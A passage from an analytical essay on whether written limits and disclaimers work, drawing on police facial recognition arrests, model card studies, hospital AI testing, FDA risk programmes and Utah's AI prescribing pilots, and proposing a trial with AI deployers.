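A warning about wrong answers would also fail to address much of what goes wrong when people ask a chatbot for medical help. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of ten medical situations. Working alone, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. The models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. If a patient leaves out an important symptom, the chatbot needs to ask about it, because a reminder that AI can make mistakes won't prompt the patient to mention it.

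Dropping "I am not a doctor" therefore probably does little harm by itself. The harm would be greater if models' answers also no longer indicated when a particular answer was uncertain, or which symptoms needed a doctor that day. Putting the old sentence back on every answer would mostly create another disclaimer like the one on supplement labels. Providers would do better to test statements tied to the question, such as "I can't judge this rash without knowing whether you have a fever", and count how many people then supply the missing fact or see a doctor when they should.

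### From individual users to companies

The case against relying on general disclaimers is fairly strong, since they have done badly with supplements and mutual funds and have shown little benefit with AI. Specific statements have done better in several experiments, including the one in which doctors became more doubtful about a fish oil drug after reading about failed trials of similar drugs. But the effects were often modest, and the best evidence about AI comes from classification tasks.

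None of these experiments tested a company deciding whether and how to deploy an AI system. The participants were students, consultants, doctors and members of the public, most of whom decided alone and within minutes. A company can take weeks, ask the provider questions and run its own tests. Unlike people in an online survey, it may also have a launch date and a sales target to meet.

Whether a disclaimer is general or specific could matter even more to a company. An engineer who knows that the assistant is unreliable on returned goods can send every question about returns to staff, but can do little with "AI can make mistakes" except copy it onto the shop's website, where customers will probably ignore it.

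## What organisations that deploy AI do with stated limits

Police departments that use facial recognition provide the fullest record of how organisations treat a stated limit. A detective uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database of photographs, often mug shots, for the most similar faces. Many departments tell their officers that a match is only a lead, which means officers may investigate the person but need other evidence before making an arrest.

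This limit is needed because the software ranks faces by resemblance, so it can return a list of names even when the culprit is not in the database. If it mistook one stranger in 10,000 for the person in the picture, a search of 250,000 mug shots would produce about 25 lookalikes, and at most one person on the list could be the culprit.

### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether police keep to the limit that a facial recognition match alone does not justify an arrest. Reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of these departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people based on a match, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most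 cases this broke the department's own rules.

One police report called an unchecked result a "100% match". Another said that officers had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. The Post attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints near the top of a computer's list. Ranking faces in a list may have a similar effect, which a general notice in a policy document has to counteract.

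The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But according to Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University, nobody has independently tested it as police use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from several candidates. An officer who has heard only that the software is highly accurate won't know that the accuracy was measured under different conditions.

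### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. The lead detective studied surveillance video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called the guard, who remembered almost nothing. Months later, the detective uploaded a still from the video to a regional facial recognition program. In the still, a hood and a surgical mask hid part of an attacker's face.

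The detective had at least two written limits to follow. The program's user manual required a high-quality image, and the city's policy called results "nonscientific" and said they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* reports that the technology supplier had also advised that a match is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

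The software returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the crime scene. In August 2021 officers showed the guard photographs of six men. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure. A second detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. The guard chose Gatlin, and the detective replied "Okay!" and had the guard sign the photograph.

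Police arrested Gatlin within a week and wrote in their complaint that he "has been identified", without explaining how. He could not pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. He thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but after eight months he had no way to prove it.

A body-camera recording of the photo session became known only when an officer mentioned it during questioning, months after the arrest. In February 2024 a judge watched it and immediately ruled that the prosecution could not use the identification. Gatlin's lawyer asked the lead detective whether he considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped all charges the next month.

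That answer doesn't show what the detective believed in 2021. He may never have read the policy, or he may have thought the guard's choice satisfied it. The words "sole basis" permit that interpretation, because a match plus a witness is two pieces of evidence.

They are not independent, though. A witness's choice is informative only if the witness is less likely to pick an innocent person than the culprit. Facial recognition selects people who look like the culprit, so an innocent person it selects will probably look like the culprit to the witness too. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, said of such witnesses, "Of course they're going to pick him." The same resemblance can mislead an officer who compares the two photographs by eye.

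Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed tainted lineups like this. A better limit would tell officers which evidence counts. Detroit adopted such a limit when it settled a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar rule into law.

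### When the limit doesn't travel with the match

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name.

The investigator told one county's police that the identification came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. One county's unverified lead then looked like supporting evidence for the next. Even careful officers in those two counties couldn't have applied a rule about facial recognition, because they didn't know anyone had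 used it.

The institute's sentence on page 42 of the GPT-5.5 system card could be lost in this way before it reaches an engineer. A limit is less likely to be lost when anyone who passes on a result must include its source and limits. Someone passing on a facial recognition match, for example, would have to include the software used, the quality of the image and the words "not an identification".

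### Known wrongful arrests up to 2026

In January 2025, the Post counted eight people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. By 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14. Their organisation campaigns against the technology and has acted for at least two of the 14, but they give names, places and dates that others can check.

Their list leaves out two people, including Jason Vernau, one of the Post's eight. He spent three days in jail in Miami in 2024. The software had correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and he was there to cash a legitimate check. His case shows that officers need other evidence even when the match is right.

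The other is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Including both men brings the total to 16. Police arrested at least seven of the 16 in 2024 or 2025. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) gives a compatible figure of over a dozen.

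Osorio's case also shows that having the right written rule may not be enough. According to his complaint, Florence's policy treats facial recognition only as a source of leads. The Post had found four arrests there without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor told the paper that he trusted officers to use "common sense". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed in November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

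In another lawsuit, Angela Lipps of Tennessee is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective after six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In a case against the Reno police, liability depends on how the department trained its officers (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026).

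The rise from eight to 16 doesn't show that the problem doubled. Police arrested Williams in 2021, but the ACLU added her case to its list only in 2026, so other cases from that period may still be unknown. Lawyers and reporters have also become better at finding such cases.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

The arrests show that a written notice can fail. Working out how often would require knowing how many matches police received and what they did after each one. Most departments don't have to report that they use facial recognition, and few keep detailed records. Only seven states have laws that explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose its use.

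The Post's figure of 15 out of 23 is easy to misread as a failure rate of 65%. It is the share of departments with at least one such arrest in their records. If officers break the rule in a fraction *r* of arrests that follow a match, and a department makes *n* of these arrests independently, its chance of appearing among the 15 is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A department with 50 arrests and a 2% violation rate has a 64% chance of at least one violation. A department with five arrests and a 20% rate has a 67% chance. The Post's result is about equally compatible with both rates. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, because they were the ones with usable records.

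Wrongful arrests are an even worse measure, since breaking the rule doesn't always lead to one. One of the four people in Florence pleaded guilty to theft. Some wrongful arrests may also go uncounted, because an innocent person can plead guilty or fail to find an alibi.

The successes are harder to count than the failures. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators who used facial recognition also collected phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Many local detectives presumably drop a lead when they find an alibi, but newspapers don't report it. There is also no comparison group of departments without a notice, so it is unclear whether the notices prevented many bad arrests or hardly any.

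### Whether limits reach deployers at all

Many organisations that build on AI models have much less guidance than the St. Louis detective, who had a policy and a manual. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, encourages developers to publish a model card with each one. In October 2022, only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site had cards, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024).

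Only 17.4% of these cards had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. More than half of the models had no card, so only about 7% of all models had a limitations section. The count relied on keywords in headings, so it may have missed limits that developers described elsewhere.

Popular models were better documented. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and 39 of the 100 most downloaded models had a limitations section. But limitations sections often left out useful information. Across all the cards, about 30% of these sections discussed the training data and 27% the model's own weaknesses. Of the sections on how to use a model, only 8.1% covered misuse or uses outside its scope.

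Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged nearly 600 words. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

They added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change for the comparison models. In the earlier batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suspect the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the earlier batch. They may be right, but the two results together are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

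Even a clear increase in downloads would be weak evidence that users heed stated limits, because the experiment didn't measure what people did with the models. Suppose a model has 100 downloads a week, 30 of them for a use the developer advises against, and a new card raises the total to 129. That same total could include 10 downloads for the unsuitable use, which would mean the card worked very well, or 45, which would mean it attracted the wrong users.

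Later studies suggest that limits are now stated more often but are still hard to use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. It used a smaller sample and a broader definition than Liang and colleagues, so the higher figure is at most partly a sign of progress. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so a procurement officer comparing five models might have to look in five different places. The paper recommends that developers also publish their documentation in a standard format that software can read.

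### How developers write about limits

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Their answers help explain why the sections contain so little.

Some developers saw the section as legal protection. One said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that users would know "we are not liable for anything". Like "AI can make mistakes", a disclaimer on every card gives a deployer no reason to prefer one model to another.

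Companies also have a marketing reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses. A developer at a start-up believed his company could measure bias or false answers, but it had chosen to report efficiency first because that helped sell the model. Another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Both may be making sensible commercial decisions, because if only one company publishes its model's failures, a careless buyer will think that model is the worst.

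Developers also report what is easy to measure. One developer tested his model for bias because a standard benchmark took little work to add, but left out hallucinations (invented facts) because he rarely saw other companies report them. A deployer could easily take that omission to mean that the model doesn't hallucinate.

Several developers doubted that anyone reads these sections. One had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on bias or limitations. Another said that users skip the documentation and ask him in a chat forum what the model does. His answer may be more useful than the card to the person who asks, but the next engineer on that person's team won't see it.

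Developers often leave checking to the deployer. One team used its card to tell users to test the model again in their own final use. This is good advice, since the team can't know every setting, but it doesn't specify what to test, and the deployer may assume that the developer has already covered the serious risks. Cards were much more specific where an ethics team had helped. One disclosed that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked.

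The sample was small, and people who volunteer to talk about documentation probably care about it more than most. Tang and colleagues also spoke only to the people who write the cards, and few studies have examined how deployers read them.

### What popular cards contain

If deployers rewarded honest model cards, developers would have a reason to write them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Cards for popular models had a median length of about 450 to 480 words, roughly twice that of cards for unpopular ones, and included more code examples and links.

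The researchers read 18 of the popular cards. Of these, 17 included code examples and 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. They did not do the same for unpopular cards, so these counts can't show whether stating limits helps or hurts a model's popularity. A well-known company may also write longer cards and attract more users for unrelated reasons. Still, engineers are probably more likely to copy the code example than any other part of the card. A developer could put the most important limit there, such as in a comment directly above the line that connects the model to other tools.

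In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found a risk assessment in four of five model cards that earlier researchers had praised, but in only two of five cards for trending models. Ten cards are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is a reason not to judge ordinary practice by the best examples.

### Cards for models that anyone can download

Limits are especially hard to pass on when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, train it further and publish the result as a new model. The original developer usually can't see who is using it or for what.

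Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the models had safety-specific fields, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable uses. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up about 19% of the sample, but the cards don't mention it, so a deployer who reads only the card won't learn about it there.

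The safety text was often a general statement such as "may generate harmful content", with no details of how the developer had tested the model or what had gone wrong. Chae and colleagues also found that cards rarely list the other models used to develop a new one, for example to generate its training data. Without that list, a deployer can't tell whether a known fault in an older model might have carried over.

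About 61% of the models came with a standard open-source licence that gives users broad permission. Such a licence is hard to reconcile with a model card that lists forbidden uses, however a court would rule. A deployer who sees that the two documents disagree will probably follow the more convenient one.

Chae and colleagues compared models within the top 500 and found no relationship between a model's popularity and the number of safety terms in its card. Wu and colleagues counted all words, compared the top tenth of a much larger group with the bottom four-fifths, and found that popular models have longer cards. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because popular models' documentation may be better in general without including more about safety.

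*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* argues for a standard safety card, a standard use policy and a licence that supports both. These would make the limits clearer and more consistent, but the paper doesn't test whether deployers would then follow them.

### Whether hospitals check that a model works locally

A deployer can also respond to a limit by testing the system in its own setting. The best data on such testing come from American hospitals, because a national survey covers it. Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or return after discharge. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had such models in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

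A medical model that worked for its developer may do badly elsewhere because the patients differ. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time. This was far below the advertised performance, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

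Everson, Nong and Richwine analysed the 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025). The table covers the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models.

| Check using the hospital's own data | Hospitals that did this for most or all models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
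| None of the three | 32.6% |

Healthcare Dive reports higher figures for the same year, with 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. These appear to include hospitals that had checked only some of their models. The lower figures matter more for a patient, because the hospital may not have checked the model used in their care.

Hospitals seem to check models more carefully where they expect more danger. An earlier study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly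 regard administrative uses as low-risk. A model that schedules appointments badly, for example, could delay treatment.

Whether deployers act on stated limits also depends on their money and expertise. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. A small rural hospital may know that a model needs local testing but have nobody who can do it. A ready-made test would be more useful to such a hospital than a stronger warning.

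These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do, since hospitals reported on themselves and only about half of those invited took part. The survey also doesn't record how thorough the tests were or what happened afterwards, so a hospital that found a poor result and kept using the model would count as having tested it. Even by these figures, around a third of hospitals using predictive models did none of these checks consistently. Their field has trained staff and a long tradition of testing, so an online shop with one engineer is unlikely to do better unprompted.

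### A trial with deployers

None of these studies varied a stated limit and then observed what organisations deployed. The model card experiment came closest, but it measured downloads rather than deployment. Experiments on individual users can't show how organisations would respond, because organisations make these decisions differently.

A provider with several hundred new business customers could run the missing trial. Suppose it sells an assistant like the one for online shops and has not tested that assistant with access to a customer's order database. The provider could randomly assign each new customer to one of three groups.

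| Arm | Wording | Where the customer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "We have not validated the assistant for all integrations. Use with caution." | System card and welcome email |
| Specific limit | "We have not tested the assistant with an order database. It could open the wrong customer's record. Run the attached test before you connect one." | System card and welcome email |
| Specific limit at setup | The same specific wording | The same places, and the screen where an engineer connects the database |

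Every customer would receive the test. Comparing the general disclaimer with the specific limit would show the effect of better wording. Comparing the two arms that receive the specific limit would show whether repeating it at the moment of decision helps.

The main outcome would be the share of customers who, 90 days later, have a live assistant connected to a database without having passed the test. The provider can get this from its own records. A short questionnaire afterwards would show whether engineers had missed the limit, misunderstood it, thought it didn't apply or knowingly overridden it.

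Suppose 40% of customers deploy out of scope after the general disclaimer, and the provider wants to detect a fall to 25%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The trial needs about 150 organisations per arm, or 450 in total. If the provider wants to make two comparisons and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the trial needs about 180 per arm. The required number also depends heavily on the starting rate, meaning the share of customers who deploy out of scope before the trial. If that rate were only 20%, detecting the same proportional fall, to 12.5%, would take about 375 organisations per arm. A small pilot should therefore measure the starting rate first.

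The provider must count every customer it assigned, including those who never launched. Otherwise a warning that deterred cautious customers could look like a failure, because only reckless ones would be left in the sample. But a fall in out-of-scope use could also come from customers who gave up on the assistant altogether, so the provider should report separately how many launched within the limit, launched outside it and did not launch. This would reveal the kind of spillover that followed some drug warnings.

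An agency that builds assistants for three shops may see all three versions of the limit, which could distort the trial's results. The provider should therefore assign all of an agency's shops to the same arm. Shops that share an agency tend to make similar choices, so the trial would also need more organisations. With three shops per agency and a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, it would need about 20% more, or 180 per arm for a single comparison.

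Some customers may copy order data into the assistant through their own software, which the provider's settings would not show. If this is more common after a specific warning, the trial would record evasion as compliance. The researchers could check by inspecting a random sample of deployments in each arm. People also behave better when they know someone is watching, so the provider should tell customers in general terms that it studies its documentation, and give them the details afterwards. An outside group should publish the analysis plan in advance and do the analysis, because the provider would prefer to find that its warnings work.

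Giving some customers a vaguer warning is defensible only while nobody knows that the use is harmful. The trial should therefore exclude pasted emails, which have already caused a leak. If the database connection exposes anyone's records, the provider should stop the trial and tell all customers at once.

Police facial recognition may be suitable for a similar trial. Hundreds of departments in Michigan and Florida can search statewide systems, which may be enough for a trial. The operator could give some departments the usual notice and others a notice on every result listing what counts as independent evidence. Reviewers who don't know which notice a department received could check the case files for such evidence. If the operator also recorded every search, the trial would measure the failure rate, which newspaper investigations can't do.

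## Backing a limit with restrictions and monitoring

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a drug's manufacturer to run a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, if it decides that a label alone won't protect patients. Congress created this power after researchers linked the painkiller Vioxx to many deaths from heart attack and stroke.

The mildest of the FDA's risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programmes give patients a leaflet and send doctors information. Stricter ones add "elements to assure safe use", which may require doctors to complete training and enrol before prescribing, patients to sign a form or join a registry, and pharmacists to see a blood test result before dispensing. Of the 63 programmes running in May 2023, 59 had such elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The FDA sets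 the requirements, but the manufacturer designs and runs the programme and reports on whether it works.

### The fentanyl programme

One of the strictest programmes covered fast-acting fentanyl, which patients take as a lozenge, tablet, film, or oral or nasal spray. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times more powerful than morphine. The FDA approved these products only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock and are tolerant to them. In anyone else, a dose can stop breathing. The label defines tolerance as taking at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

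The programme began in December 2011. Prescribers and pharmacists had to enrol and repeat their training every two years, and only enrolled pharmacies could dispense the drugs. Patients signed a form saying they understood the risks. The manufacturers regularly surveyed all three groups to check what they knew.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme. In surveys after a year, only 11.6% of prescribers and 7.9% of pharmacists wrongly said that patients without opioid tolerance could receive the drugs. But at five years, insurance claims showed that 34.6% to 55.4% of patients, depending on the product, lacked that tolerance. The programme had a plan for dealing with prescribers who broke the rules, yet the documents contained no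 report of a prescriber being removed for inappropriate prescribing.

The surveys missed the problem partly because they tested whether doctors knew the rule, but following it also requires checking what each patient has taken over the past week and converting that to an equivalent dose of morphine. Harder questions did reveal some confusion. In the fifth year, 23% of prescribers wrongly said that patients could continue taking fentanyl after stopping their regular opioid, according to *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General.

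The surveys also counted prescribers, while the claims counted patients, and a small share of prescribers can put a large share of patients at risk. If 12 of 100 prescribers misunderstood the rule and had 50 fentanyl patients each, while the other 88 had 10 each, the 12 would be treating 600 of the 1,480 patients, or 41%.

Some prescribers knowingly went outside the label. In the fourth year, 34.2% said they had prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. A year later, only about 18% believed that the FDA had approved this use. Prescribers explained that other drugs had failed and that fentanyl worked well and quickly. These answers concern opioid-tolerant patients, so they don't explain the prescriptions for other patients. But they show that training can teach doctors the limits without changing what they do. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, spoke of a possible "disconnect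 between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior", as Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*.

Reports of side effects could not fill the gap, because they did not record whether the patient had been tolerant. Claims data can miss opioids that a patient paid for in cash, so some patients who seemed to lack tolerance may have had it.

The programme probably did some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, a study of Medicare claims from 2010 to 2014, found a lasting fall in the share of prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance. Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019) reports that these patients had received 30% of first prescriptions, and that prescribing to them fell by 22.5% after the programme started and then by about 2% a month. It also reports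 that total prescribing fell by 26.7% in the first year but then returned nearly to its old level, and that 72% of prescriptions over the whole period were for patients without cancer.

The FDA was slow to act on what it learned. In December 2015 the manufacturers submitted data suggesting that 42% of patients had lacked tolerance when they first received the drugs. The agency asked for more analysis, as it had after earlier reports. It announced stricter rules in March 2019, which took effect in March 2021. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, prescribers then had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. Before each dispensing, the pharmacy had to check for changes and get authorisation from the programme. Every outpatient also joined a registry.

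This design is much better because someone has to check the patient each time. But there is little evidence of its effect, and there may never be much, because prescriptions had already fallen sharply by 2019 and the manufacturers stopped making the drugs in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The FDA says it did not ask them to stop.

### Did a signed form end the use of anaemia drugs?

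Epoetin and darbepoetin make the body produce more red blood cells, so some anaemic patients can avoid a transfusion. They also raise the risk of blood clots and early death in cancer patients. The FDA added a boxed warning in March 2007. In March 2010 it added a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for cancer patients, who had to sign a form acknowledging the risks.

*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among patients with anaemia from chemotherapy in the US veterans' health system, epoetin use fell from 22% in 2005 to 1% by 2012, and darbepoetin use from 11% to 1%. Use was already falling before the 2007 warning, dropped further when the warning came out, and was negligible by 2010, so the decline is hard to credit to the form.

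The form may have affected the few patients who still received the drugs. After 2010, doctors started treatment at an average haematocrit (the percentage of blood made up of red cells) of 21%, down from 30%, so they were apparently saving the drugs for patients with worse anaemia. However, this change could also have had causes other than the form.

Kidney patients on dialysis take the same drugs, and the 2007 warning told their doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid a transfusion. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) compared prescribing in the 30 months before and after the warning. The average weekly dose was 7% lower afterwards, but the researchers found no significant change at the time of the warning.

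| | Cancer, veterans' system | Cancer, Medicare | Dialysis, Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form | From 2010 | From 2010 | None during the study |
| Payment | Doctors earn a fixed salary | Doctors could profit from each dose, but from 2007 Medicare stopped paying for patients with a haematocrit above 30% | Clinics could profit from each dose |
| Result | Use fell to 1% for each drug, mostly before the form | Use fell by 20 percentage points after the warning and the payment change | No clear change after the warning |

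Payment explains this pattern better than the form does. Anaemia drugs brought in about 22% of dialysis clinics' income, and clinics that lowered the dose would have lost some of it. The average dose fell immediately by 2,487 units a week at non-profit clinics, from about 13,500, but did not change significantly at for-profit clinics. In Medicare cancer care, the warning and the payment limit came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

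But payment can't be the whole explanation. After the warning, one large for-profit dialysis chain lowered its doses, while the largest non-profit chain raised them. Medical need also differed. Nearly all patients with kidney failure are anaemic, and the FDA's warning was for their doctors to adjust the dose, so doctors would still have used the drugs even if they had all complied. In the veterans' system, doctors had probably responded to trials published from 2003 on, well before the FDA acted.

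### Five ways to restrict an AI system

An AI provider can back a limit with similar measures. The table applies five of them, from weakest to strongest, to one limit on the customer-service assistant: nobody has tested it with access to a shop's order database.

| Restriction | What it would mean for the database | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | An engineer ticks a box confirming that they have read the limit | The engineer ticks it without reading |
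| Contract terms | The shop promises not to connect the database without testing | Nobody checks |
| Proof of local testing | The shop submits a passed test before the provider enables the connection | The test is too easy, or covers an old version |
| Access by approved use | The provider enables the connection only for named tasks, such as giving delivery dates | The shop starts using it for something else |
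| Technical block | The software retrieves only an order whose number and postcode the customer has typed | The shop builds its own connection |

The table orders the measures by how much each relies on the shop's goodwill, though no experiment has established this order. The first fentanyl programme looked strict but relied heavily on acknowledgements, since training, enrolment and signatures show only that someone has seen a rule. The 2021 version moved down the table by requiring proof for each patient.

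A contract can forbid out-of-scope use and also give the company a reason to prevent it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms on which Nolla Health may let an AI prescribe acne treatments. The company may not use its exemption from the usual rules for any service outside its approved proposal, disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, or suggest in its advertising that the state endorses the product. The ban on disclaimers gives the company a reason to keep use within scope, whereas a notice that "AI can make mistakes" mostly shifts responsibility for those mistakes to the user.

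Utah also requires proof by testing from Legion, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. A physician reviews the next 1,000 after the prescription goes out, and the target rises to 99%. The system may not change a dose, and it must pass the patient to a human if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

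### The Utah acne pilot

Nolla Health's one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026, and unlike Legion's system, its AI can start a new prescription. Bruce (2026) describes the approval in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's clinicians handle any other medication. Sunil (2026) adds in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

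Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the three stages of review:

| Stage | Who reviews the prescriptions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | |

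To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The third stage can therefore start no earlier than late December 2026.

These targets are less demanding than they look. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so the pilot would probably pass this test even if the AI prescribed badly. The physicians' agreement with the AI is more informative, but 95 agreements in 100 cases give a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%. The physicians also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, and may accept it too readily, as some police officers did with facial recognition matches. The pilot would be more informative if the physicians wrote down their own choice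 before seeing the AI's.

In the third stage, a bad prescription has only a one in ten chance of review unless something visibly goes wrong. The short drug list matters most here because it limits the harm even when nobody reviews the prescription. But it can't ensure a correct diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient will get a permitted cream for the wrong disease.

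In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, a much longer list than the acne pilot's. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend that programme immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. After the programme had run for about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible weaknesses against deliberate misuse. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. For the acne pilot, the state involved members of the licensing board.

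### What to block, monitor and leave as text

The provider of the customer-service assistant can use its earlier estimates of harm and lost benefit to decide how to back each limit. It can block dangerous uses that shops would hardly miss, monitor valuable but untested ones, and rely on the written limit alone where the risk is minor.

| Use | Measure | Data | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
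| Pasted emails | Block | Number of messages blocked | A confirmed leak from an email that got through | Repair the block that day and tell the shops |
| Advice on combining medicines | Block until tested | Number of questions blocked | A dangerous answer gets through | Repair the block that day and warn the shop |
| Order database | Proof of testing, plus the block in the earlier table | Version number and latest test result | A new version or a failed nightly test | Pause access until the shop passes again |
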